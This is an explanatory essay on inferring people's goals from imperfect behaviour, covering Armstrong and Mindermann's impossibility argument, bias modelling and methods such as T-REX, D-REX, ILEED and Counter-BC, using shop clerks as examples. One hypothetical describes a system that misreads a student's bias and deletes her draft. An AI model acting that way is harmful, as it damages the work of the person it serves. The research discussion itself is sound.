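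In science, many theories can fit the same data, and researchers prefer the simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. The second step is meant to show that simplicity doesn't help here. It uses three absurd pairs, all built from the policy π itself. Let R_π give a score of 1 to whatever the person does in a situation and 0 to everything else. Let p_π be the planner that always produces π, and let p_g be a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate score. A minus sign before a planner means that it acts as it would for the opposite goal, so −p(R) = p(−R).

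| Pair | What it implies about the clerk | Errors in his log | What a system pursuing that goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | He wants nothing and acts as he does anyway | None | Anything at all |
| (p_g, R_π) | He wants to do exactly what he does | None | The same as the clerk, Fridays included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | He wants to avoid doing what he does, and always fails | Every action | Anything except what the clerk does |

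Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code will apply p to R to produce π, and a few more will turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. The absurd pairs therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

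Reversing both the goal and the planning also adds very little to the length of an account. If one reasonable account is that the clerk wants to prevent fraud and sometimes makes mistakes, another of nearly the same length predicts the same actions by saying that he wants fraud and plans so badly that he usually prevents it.

The last step concerns the reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what the person wants and where he goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer than the shortest pair, for three reasons:

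- It has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference.
- People disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change his mind. Any particular verdict therefore adds information that isn't in the behaviour.
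- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time, without success.

If this is right, a search for the simplest explanation will choose an absurd pair, or something like one, over the reasonable pair.

### Testing the argument

The first step holds because the proof needs only the freedom to choose any planner. But the division into a planner and a reward is a way of describing people, and the brain may have no matching division. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* accepts this and compares attributing preferences to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. We attribute preferences, by contrast, in order to satisfy them. If the brain has no such division, choosing the simplest one is even less likely to give us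 the right one.

Whether the absurd pairs are nearly the simplest depends on the programming language, because a language could have the reasonable pair built in as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which the extra steps are short. This is fair, but an explanation that is nearly the simplest can still be much less probable than the simplest one. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves an explanation's weight, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, it could therefore get far more weight than the absurd pairs. But a difference of 20 bits is so small that choosing a different language could reverse the order.

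The conclusion depends heavily on the last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. Their reasons show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. If the clerk really does pursue certain goals with certain weaknesses, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour may contain those same goals and weaknesses. It would then identify his errors without being any longer.

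*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case by saying that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than his behaviour, so the rest has to come from other assumptions. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a short program can contain facts about its own workings that its output doesn't reveal.

In physics, too, different theories can fit the same observations. A "law" that simply lists every event would describe the history of the universe, though physicists prefer laws that are short and useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which of them we use. It does matter which preferences we attribute to the clerk, because a system that acts for him has to know whether he wants fraud or wants to prevent it.

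The conjecture is unproven but likely, because evolution shaped the brain's processes together and need not have left a separate goal among them. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, because the absurd pairs can also be made to run quickly.

If the conjecture holds, no method can reliably infer what a person wanted from only their policy and a general preference for simplicity, and therefore no such method can reliably identify the person's errors. It may still be possible to predict or copy the behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when the purpose is imitation, the inferred goal needn't match the expert's true intentions as long as it helps the copy to imitate.

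The result does not make intentions unknowable. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational choice. Even a weak normative assumption can rule out many explanations. If we assume that the clerk gets what he wants more often than he would by chance, we can reject the explanation that he wants fraud, but we would still have to choose between haste and a wish for shorter queues.

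### What remains unclear when the planner is known

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming a planner. A common choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including its later consequences.

Even if this assumption is correct, behaviour doesn't fully determine the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the observer can recover the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and let β be the weight that the person gives to the next step relative to this one. The reward

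r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation, then leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. The person gains a bonus on entering each situation and pays it back on leaving, so over a long run the bonuses cancel. Only the −Φ of the starting situation remains, and no action can change that.

More observation can resolve this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 proof that watching someone in two environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. But the proof assumes that the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because the planner is unknown, so observing the person in more environments does not solve it.

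A good fit doesn't show that the assumed model of how the expert chooses actions is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that noisy rationality, in its standard formal version, can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. One such explanation sets the reward for each action to log π(a | s), the behavioural cloning penalty with its sign reversed. The model then predicts the policy exactly, and the expert appears to want whatever he tends to do. The method always produces an answer, but if the expert isn't noisily rational, the answer may not be his actual goal.

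### Assuming a particular bias

An observer who knows how an expert goes wrong can allow for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as using Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with specific planning biases. One of these biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards and so reverse their earlier plans. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead assume that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Their method can infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

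Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect behaviour would, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a route near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward he prefers, so his choice reveals nothing about his preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward he wants more, so an observer who knows he is over-optimistic can tell which reward he prefers.

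A system that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong goal from a person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

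The refund clerk's log can imply opposite goals on Fridays, depending on what we assume about his errors. Under noisy rationality, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. From Monday to Thursday, the check is worth log(95/5), or 2.9, more to him than skipping it. On Fridays it is worth log(20/80), or −1.4, so he appears to prefer skipping it. Suppose instead that haste makes him forget the check on 79% of Friday's refunds, and that he makes it 95% of the time when he remembers. This also gives a rate of 20% on Fridays, but the check is then worth 2.9 more to him than skipping it on Fridays too. Another year of Friday records would make both estimates more precise but would not show which is right.

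Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that even a very slight mismatch can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose the clerk is noisily rational and dislikes paying on forged receipts so much that he would choose to do so only once in a million cases. The difference in value between refusing and paying is then log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Now suppose he also presses the wrong button once in a thousand cases. His behaviour changes by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a method that doesn't allow for wrong buttons will infer a difference of about log(1,000), or 6.9, and so underestimate his dislike of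 paying on forged receipts by half.

### Learning the bias from known goals

A system could learn an expert's bias from tasks in which the goal is already known, rather than assume the bias. For example, if a player serving in a game wants to win, the observer can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and use the player's choices to infer what he believes about the game. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions such a case. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites another, in which Milliken and Hollinger estimated a person's driving skill, knowing that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

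Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a planner in this way. Their experts were simulated agents that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each grid. One agent was rational, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The team also made a noisy version of each, making 12 experts in all. They trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and then had it infer the rewards in 1,000 more.

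A second method worked without known rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the expert's behaviour. Without the rational starting point, the method could have inferred that the expert was trying to do as badly as possible at the opposite goal.

The team scored each method by having a program pursue the inferred goal and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it obtained. The team also tested how well each method predicted the expert's moves in new grids with the same rewards but with the walls moved.

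| How the method treats the expert | Reward, average over 12 experts | Reward, rational expert | Moves predicted, rational expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a rational expert | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns the planner with no rational starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
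| Assumes near-rationality and calculates plans exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The fifth method predicted the rational expert's moves best, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. The last method inferred the most useful goals, even though its predictions were the worst. Prediction scores were low partly because several moves are often equally good. These results are close to what the theorem would lead us to expect. A method can predict accurately without dividing goal from planner correctly, so testing it on held-out behaviour can't show that it has found the right division.

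Both methods that used extra information to learn how the expert plans did better on average than assuming a fixed planner. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this advantage was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to approximate planning. Their results support this for experts who acted without noise, but not for every noisy expert. Exact planning beat both learning methods for all six experts without noise, even though five of them were biased. But for two of the noisy experts, it obtained only 8.7% of the reward, while the network that learned from known goals obtained 91.4% and 79.2%.

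The task was also easier in the experiment than it would be with people, because each simulated expert had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. If so, we might learn little about how the refund clerk handles refunds by studying how he handles exchanges.

### Why the model of mistakes matters most

Christiano argues that modelling a person's mistakes is the hardest part of inferring their goals. In what he calls the "easy" version of the problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and we need only find a reasonable approximation to what they want. He thinks even this version remains wide open.

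His reason is that better prediction doesn't lead to better decisions. A perfectly accurate model of an expert will do exactly what the expert does. To do better, a system must discard some of the expert's behaviour, and only a model of the expert's mistakes can identify which parts. He writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought". Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because training rewards only accurate prediction.

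Christiano thinks existing methods may be enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, when people behave almost rationally and their errors follow a simple pattern. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also considers that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what people really want was badly defined, rather than answer it. This seems a smaller worry for checking receipts, since the possible goals are few and the shop may be able to name them.

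Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Looking inside the expert, as well as at the behaviour, might reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer the goal.

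If Alice were a computer program, her code might show what she meant to do. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so an observer would first have to decide which activity represents an estimate and which represents a wish.

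## Methods for separating the intended procedure from slips

A refund clerk's log can't show whether he forgets to check receipts on Fridays or skips the check on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests looking for the simplest explanation won't help, so the shop needs more evidence or a further assumption about his errors. It could compare repeated attempts at the same job, have someone rank his work, compare him with his colleagues, assume his errors are small, or ask him. Each method reveals only some kinds of error.

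### Repeated attempts at one task

A person who repeats a task makes different slips each time but has the same intention. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, relied on this to teach aerobatics to a remote-controlled helicopter. An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre several times, and the team treated every flight as a noisy observation of a single hidden path, the one he meant to fly.

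Averaging removed the appraiser's random errors, but it doesn't work directly on flights, because the pilot's pace varies. Suppose two flights each include one hop, and the logs give the height every second as 0, 10, 0, 0 metres in one flight and 0, 0, 10, 0 in the other. The second-by-second average is 0, 5, 5, 0, a low, drawn-out hop that the pilot neither flew nor intended. An average of this kind may even be a path that no helicopter could follow. The team therefore assumed that

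recorded position = intended position at the matching moment + drift + random error,

and wrote a program to work backwards from the recordings to the intended path:

1. **Rough physics.** From about 20 minutes of general flying, the team builds a model that predicts how the helicopter will move, given its present state and the pilot's controls.
2. **Time alignment.** The program matches each moment in a recording to a moment on the hidden path. The path has twice as many time steps as an average recording, and each recorded moment can move one, two or three steps along it. Two steps is the normal pace, so one step allows for a slow passage and three for a fast one. In the example above, this would put the two hops at the same point on the path.
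3. **Smoothing.** With the alignment fixed, the program estimates the path using a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for tracking something through noisy measurements. At each moment it combines the aligned recordings with what the physics implies from the moments before and after, and gives more weight to the more reliable source. If the recordings put the height at 10 metres with a variance of 1, and the physics implies 12 metres with a variance of 4, the estimate is 10.4 metres.
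4. **Repetition.** The program updates its estimates of how noisy the recordings and the physics are, aligns the recordings again using the new path, and repeats the process.

Drift needs separate treatment from scatter because it persists. A helicopter that is three metres too far east will still be too far east a moment later. The program therefore models a slowly changing drift for each flight and separates it from the path. If every flight drifted the same way, though, the drift would look like part of the manoeuvre. To prevent this, the team added the pilot's knowledge that a good flip stays in one place. The program treats this knowledge as another measurement with its own margin of error, since no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot.

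The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although the team had not specified that loops should be round. The team also tried a "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. Repeated attempts to fly one along a hand-written path failed, but the learned path worked the first time. The helicopter's root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres on its first flight of a complete airshow, and fell to 1.75 metres after the team used the helicopter's own flights to improve the model of how it responds.

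Coates and colleagues write that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, say more cautiously that it flew as well as the pilot and often better. The pilot agreed that it had flown better than he could in his demonstrations. The evidence for this comparison is his verdict and plots of the flights. The most striking figure is for an earlier controller that followed a hand-written path. Its position during rolls varied by about 4.6 metres, compared with 2.3 metres for the new one. Part of the advantage over the pilot may also come from steadier control, since a computer might fly even one of his imperfect recordings more consistently than he could.

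The method can't detect an error if the pilot makes the same one on every flight, unless someone supplies the missing information, such as the advice to stay in one place. It also needs attempts that share an intention and are mostly good. The team recorded about ten flights of each manoeuvre and used the best five or so, so people had already removed the worst errors by eye. Few office jobs repeat so exactly. The refund clerk never gets the same customer, receipt and queue twice, and he may intend different things on different days.

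### Rankings of better and worse attempts

Someone who can't perform a task well may still recognise a good attempt. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such judgements in a method called T-REX. It takes a set of attempts, ranked from worst to best, and looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to the better ones. If R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of two attempts, T-REX gives the probability that j is better as

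P(j better than i) = exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j)).

Training minimises the penalty −log P over the pairs in which j has the higher rank. If the worse attempt gets a total reward of 1 and the better one gets 3, P is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If the totals were reversed, the penalty would be 2.13. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

A copy that learns from ranked attempts can do better than any of them. Suppose three runners cover 10, 20 and 30 metres, and a judge ranks the longest run best and the shortest worst. A reward of one point per metre fits this ranking and would make 60 metres better still. However, a reward that rises up to 30 metres and then falls fits the ranking equally well. Going beyond the best attempt is therefore an improvement only if the reward keeps rising.

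Rankings also rule out two of the absurd explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. One is that the clerk wants nothing, which would make all his attempts equally good. The other is that he wants to do exactly what he does, which would make every attempt perfect. Ranking one attempt above another contradicts both.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. For the robots, the attempts came from a program at different stages of its training, and T-REX was given only some of the worst, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for one robot. The team trained the reward networks on 5,000 pairs of short extracts, each pair labelled by which attempt ranked higher. Across the robots and games, T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best attempt it was given, and it tolerated a significant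 number of ranking errors.

The robot experiments were easier than most real uses because the team ranked the attempts by their true scores, which a designer who needs T-REX wouldn't have. The attempts also came from half-trained programs, whose faults may not resemble a person's.

Rankings can be more informative than perfect demonstrations. A perfect clerk who always phones about suspicious invoices shows that phoning is best, but not whether holding them is nearly as good as phoning or as bad as paying them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves a result of this kind for reward functions. It also shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the range of possible weights, so seven comparisons exclude 99% of it. This is an ideal rate, because real comparisons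 are not random in the required sense.

D-REX, a follow-up to T-REX, needs no judge to rank the runs. It first trains a behavioural clone of the expert, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions. It ranks the runs by noise level, on the assumption that noisier runs are worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

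A theorem in the same paper guarantees this improvement if the demonstrator's score falls short of the best possible score by more than an amount that grows with the error in the learned reward. Suppose each step is worth up to one point and counts 1% less than the step before, so that a perfect run totals 100. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.01 points per step, the demonstrator must fall short by more than two points, plus an allowance for imperfect training, for the guarantee to hold. A mediocre demonstrator easily falls that far short, but an excellent one may not.

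D-REX assumes that a clone of the expert performs worse as more noise is added to its actions. This suits random errors but not habits. The accounts clerk holds large invoices from new suppliers much more often than those from established ones. As noise makes the clone choose between "hold" and "pay" at random, both hold rates move towards 50% and the gap between them shrinks. The gap is therefore widest in the runs with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest, so it will learn to reward distrust of new suppliers.

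A human judge may do no better, since a manager who shares the clerk's suspicions will give a high rank to work that reflects them. T-REX can also fail to reward something that all the attempts have in common. If the clerk checks the supplier's bank details in every attempt, good or bad, the check doesn't affect the ranking. The learned reward may then give the check no value, and a system trained on this reward may stop making it.

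### Comparing people of different skill

Many imitation methods assume a single expert, as Osa and colleagues point out. When several people contribute to a log, knowing who did what is additional evidence. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use it in a method called ILEED. They assume that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy, π*, and that less skilled people act at random more often. If there are K possible actions, the policy of person i is

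πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K,

where ρᵢ(s) is that person's skill in situation s, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the right decision on an invoice is to hold it. A clerk with a skill of 0.94 presses "hold" 96% of the time and each of the other two buttons 2% of the time. A colleague with a skill of 0.4 presses "hold" 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Both the skills and the right decision are unknown, so ILEED adjusts its estimates of them until the recorded actions are as likely as possible.

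ILEED lets skill vary with the situation. It learns a list of numbers for each situation, representing the abilities it calls for, and a list for each person, representing the abilities they have. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results, and converts the total to a skill score between 0 and 1. A clerk can therefore count as an expert on foreign invoices and a novice on tax.

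Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on recordings of six people controlling a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Across seven selections from these recordings, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of trials on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong cloning method that ignored who had made each recording. The gap was larger on the two worst operators' recordings, where ILEED succeeded in 46.7% of trials and the cloning method in 39.3%. With everyone's recordings together, both methods succeeded in 78.0% of trials.

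The team also checked whether the estimated skills reflected actual skill. They sorted chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED the players' king-and-pawn endgames without the ratings. The estimated skill rose with each group, from .9207 for the weakest to .9329 for the strongest.

In these experiments, each person or group had a single skill level. Letting skill vary by situation had not improved the results, and ILEED did so only in a simulation of three small tasks. Each of the three simulated demonstrators was perfect at one task and followed a good policy only some of the time in the other two.

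| How often demonstrators followed a good policy outside their speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED combined the three specialities well when each demonstrator was poor at the other tasks, but did slightly worse than the demonstrators when all of them were good. The errors were also random by design, which matches ILEED's assumption.

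In real people, a lack of skill can be hard to distinguish from a policy that really does vary. Suppose every clerk holds a certain kind of invoice 80% of the time and presses each of the other buttons 10% of the time. They may be perfectly following a policy with those percentages, or they may have a skill of 0.7 at a policy of always holding. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can tell such cases apart under certain conditions, including that it already has the right description of the abilities each situation needs.

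Even then, it can't detect a mistake that most people share. If nine clerks wrongly distrust new suppliers and a tenth pays them promptly, the tenth will look unskilled. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and plan to consider non-random errors.

### Assuming that the intended action was close

Another possible assumption is that people's errors are small. If a novice pushes a joystick at slightly the wrong angle, the angle she intended is probably close to the one in the log. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, use this idea in a method called Counter-BC. For each recorded action a, it considers every action a′ within a distance Δ as something the person may have meant. Training minimises

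L(π) = −Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′ π̂(a′ | s) · log π(a′ | s),

where the second sum covers the actions within Δ of the recorded one, and π̂ is the policy π rescaled so that its probabilities for those actions add up to 1.

Counter-BC penalises a policy for spreading probability over several actions and for choosing actions outside the permitted range. It treats all confident choices within the range as equally good. Which one the policy learns therefore depends on what it learns to do in similar situations, because a neural network tends to respond to similar situations in similar ways.

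Suppose a person steers at 8, 12 and 9 degrees in three nearly identical situations, and Counter-BC lets the policy differ from each recorded action by up to Δ = 3 degrees. The permitted ranges are then 5 to 11, 9 to 15 and 6 to 12 degrees. A policy that always steers at 10 degrees satisfies all three and treats the differences as slips. If Δ is zero, Counter-BC is the same as ordinary cloning. If Δ is very large, any confident policy is acceptable, however little it resembles what the person did.

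In the user study, twenty people used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. After a few minutes' practice, each played for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. The team pooled the players' recordings and trained policies on samples of 10 to 160 seconds. It did this 50 times for each of four methods: Counter-BC, ordinary cloning and two others for imperfect demonstrations.

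The robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often and took less time per hit than those trained with any other method, and all these differences were statistically significant. They also moved the arm a shorter distance per hit than robots trained with two of the other three methods. The exception was a simplified version of ILEED, whose robots moved efficiently but often missed because they stayed close to where they started. This version had no information about who had made which recording, so the study didn't test ILEED itself. All 50 rounds used recordings of the same 20 people, so they are weaker evidence about how the methods would compare if other people gave the demonstrations.

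In simulations, Counter-BC outperformed ordinary cloning by 10% at driving through a junction, 21% at picking up a can and 39% at balancing a pole. It did less well when a simulated demonstrator usually acted perfectly but sometimes added a random error. In that case, a method that favours people's most common actions sometimes beat it, as expected from the argument for choosing the most likely action.

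Counter-BC can't correct a consistent error. If a person means to steer at 10 degrees but always goes too far, the recorded angles might be 12, 13 and 12. With Δ set to 3 degrees, every angle from 10 to 15 degrees is within range of all three, so nothing in the method favours 10. A slip much larger than Δ will also distort what the method learns, because the intended action then lies outside the permitted range.

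The designer has to choose Δ, and the recordings don't show how large it should be. Sagheb and Losey recommend lower values for experts and higher ones for novices. They found that too high a value can make the method worse than ordinary cloning. The method may then remove details the person intended. A learner with the same preference for consistency would treat what the refund clerk does on Fridays as slips even if the shop did have a Friday exception. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, Counter-BC will probably learn only one route, although neither is an error.

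The method suits movements better than office decisions, because there is no useful measure of how close "pay" is to "hold". Sagheb and Losey allow for other measures of distance, and for a slip of the finger the distance between the buttons on the screen might work. They also measured success in their experiments by the score in a task that everyone was trying to do well, so the results don't show how the method would treat someone who competently follows a poor procedure, such as the clerk's habit of holding invoices when she should phone.

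### Signals that people give as they act

People often signal that they have made a slip as soon as it happens, and even infants use this information. In an experiment by Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform pairs of actions that made an object do something interesting. The adult said "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others. When the infants had a turn, they copied almost twice as many of the actions marked as intended as those marked as accidental.

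Infants can also infer an intended action they have never seen. Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do things with toys, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. The infants then tended to complete the action themselves. They didn't do this after watching a mechanical device make the same movements, which suggests that they were responding to what they thought the adult wanted.

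Robots have needed more help to learn from failure. Brown and colleagues describe Grollman and Billard's method for learning from people who try a task but can't complete it. Someone first has to label the attempts as failures and sort them into those that went too far and those that fell short.

Office logs record some of the corrections people make after a slip, such as an "undo", a recalled email, or a call to the bank to stop a payment. If an accounts clerk makes 100 slips a month and reverses 80 of them straight away, her employer can find those 80 without asking her. The other 20 look like ordinary decisions, and so do her mistakes, which she has no reason to reverse because she thinks they are correct. An "undo" can also mislead, since she may have meant the original action and then received new information.

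### Asking the expert

The shop could ask the refund clerk what he means to do. Experts find it hard to explain their methods in general terms, as Sammut's crane operators and Bridgewater's investors did, but a question about a single case, such as "Did you mean to pay this one?", is easier to answer.

Asking the expert about every case would take too long, but a copy can help to choose which cases to ask about, as it did for Bridgewater's experts. Suppose a log of a clerk's 10,000 decisions contains 100 slips, and a copy's decisions differ from hers in 150 cases, including 90 of the slips. The clerk would find 90% of her slips by reviewing those 150 cases. She would be unlikely to find her systematic errors this way, because the copy has learned to repeat them.

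Experts can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. The refund clerk might likewise skip checks because customers look respectable, but believe he skips them because the queue is long.

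One way to test the expert's answers is to show him an old case again with his original decision hidden. If he decides differently, the original decision was at least partly random. If he decides the same way, the decision may reflect either his intention or a stable bias. The helicopter team's treatment of advice is also a good model for interviews. The team gave the pilot's statement a margin of error and weighed it against his flights, so that neither automatically overrode the other.

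### Corrections and results

An expert can also correct a copy while it works, and these corrections might show why the refund clerk skips the receipt check on Fridays. Suppose the copy starts to pay a refund without checking the receipt on a quiet Friday, and the clerk stops it. This suggests that he isn't following a rule with an exception for Fridays. If he also stops it on a busy Friday, he probably forgets the check when he is in a hurry, rather than skipping it deliberately to shorten the queue.

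This reasoning assumes that the expert's corrections reflect his intentions better than his own work does. That is plausible if he has time to watch the copy, but if he says nothing, he may approve or be too busy to look. He also won't correct errors that stem from a mistaken belief he shares with the copy, because those decisions will look right to him.

Records of results can reveal a mistake that the expert would defend, because they show whether the expert's actions achieve the goal. The accounts clerk believes that one in a hundred large invoices from new suppliers is fraudulent, and her employer can count the frauds among those she holds. If she is right, the chance of finding no fraud in 500 such invoices is 0.7%, compared with 61% if the true rate is one in a thousand. Finding no fraud in 500 invoices would be strong evidence against her belief.

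Often the results are known only for some of the choices. St George's could see how its own students did, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done, so it couldn't tell from results when its assessors had wrongly turned away a good applicant. Results also can't show what someone meant to do, since an accidental payment may turn out well. And they leave out harms that nobody records, such as the annoyance of honest suppliers who have to wait for their money.

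Designers can combine these methods. The helicopter team used repeated flights, chose the better ones and added the pilot's advice. But if the expert, the colleagues and the judge all share a mistake, most of the methods will treat it as part of the intended procedure. To expose it, designers need a record of results or a learner with relevant knowledge of its own.

| Method | What it adds or assumes | Errors it can't detect |
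|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Every attempt has the same intention, and slips vary | An error repeated on every attempt |
| Ranked attempts (T-REX) | Someone can tell better attempts from worse ones, and the trend continues beyond the best | The judge's own bias |
| Rankings from added noise (D-REX) | More noise makes performance worse | The expert's habits, which noise weakens along with skill |
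| Estimated skill (ILEED) | The log shows who acted, and less skilled people act more randomly | A mistake that most people share |
| Nearby actions (Counter-BC) | The intended action is within a chosen distance of the recorded one | Steady errors, and slips larger than that distance |
| Signals and reversals | People mark or undo their slips | Slips they don't notice, and all mistakes they believe to be correct |
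| Interviews | Experts know what they intended and say so honestly | Influences they are unaware of or conceal |
| Corrections | The expert is watching and corrects according to intention | Errors that the expert overlooks or agrees with |
| Records of results | Someone has chosen the goal and can see the results | Errors whose results nobody sees, and slips that turn out well |

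## Learners that know more than the expert they copy

All the information about psychosis in Goldberg's linear models came from fitting them to the clinicians' ratings. A large language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a vast amount of text before anyone uses it to copy an expert.

Suppose an accounts clerk labels old invoices as fraudulent or genuine and gets 10% of them wrong, always in the same kinds of case. Her firm then fine-tunes a language model on her labels. The model could learn to say whether an invoice is fraudulent, or to say what the clerk would say. The second rule fits her labels better, but the model would have to learn her errors from the labels themselves. The model may already represent most of what it needs for the first rule, so the labels would mainly have to indicate which task to do.

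The learner can come to favour the second rule over the first if the expert's errors are predictable. Suppose it initially gives the first rule a million times the probability of the second. The first rule allows for a 10% error rate, so it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.1. The second predicts every label with certainty, including the wrong ones. If one label in ten is wrong, the second rule becomes as probable as the first after about 43 labels. If her errors were random, no rule could predict them, and the first rule would remain more probable however many labels she supplied. Neural networks don't compare rules this explicitly, but experiments show a similar drift from the task towards the supervisor's errors.

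### Supervision by a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the person:

1. The team fine-tunes a small model on correct answers. This is the *weak supervisor*, which plays the part of the expert.
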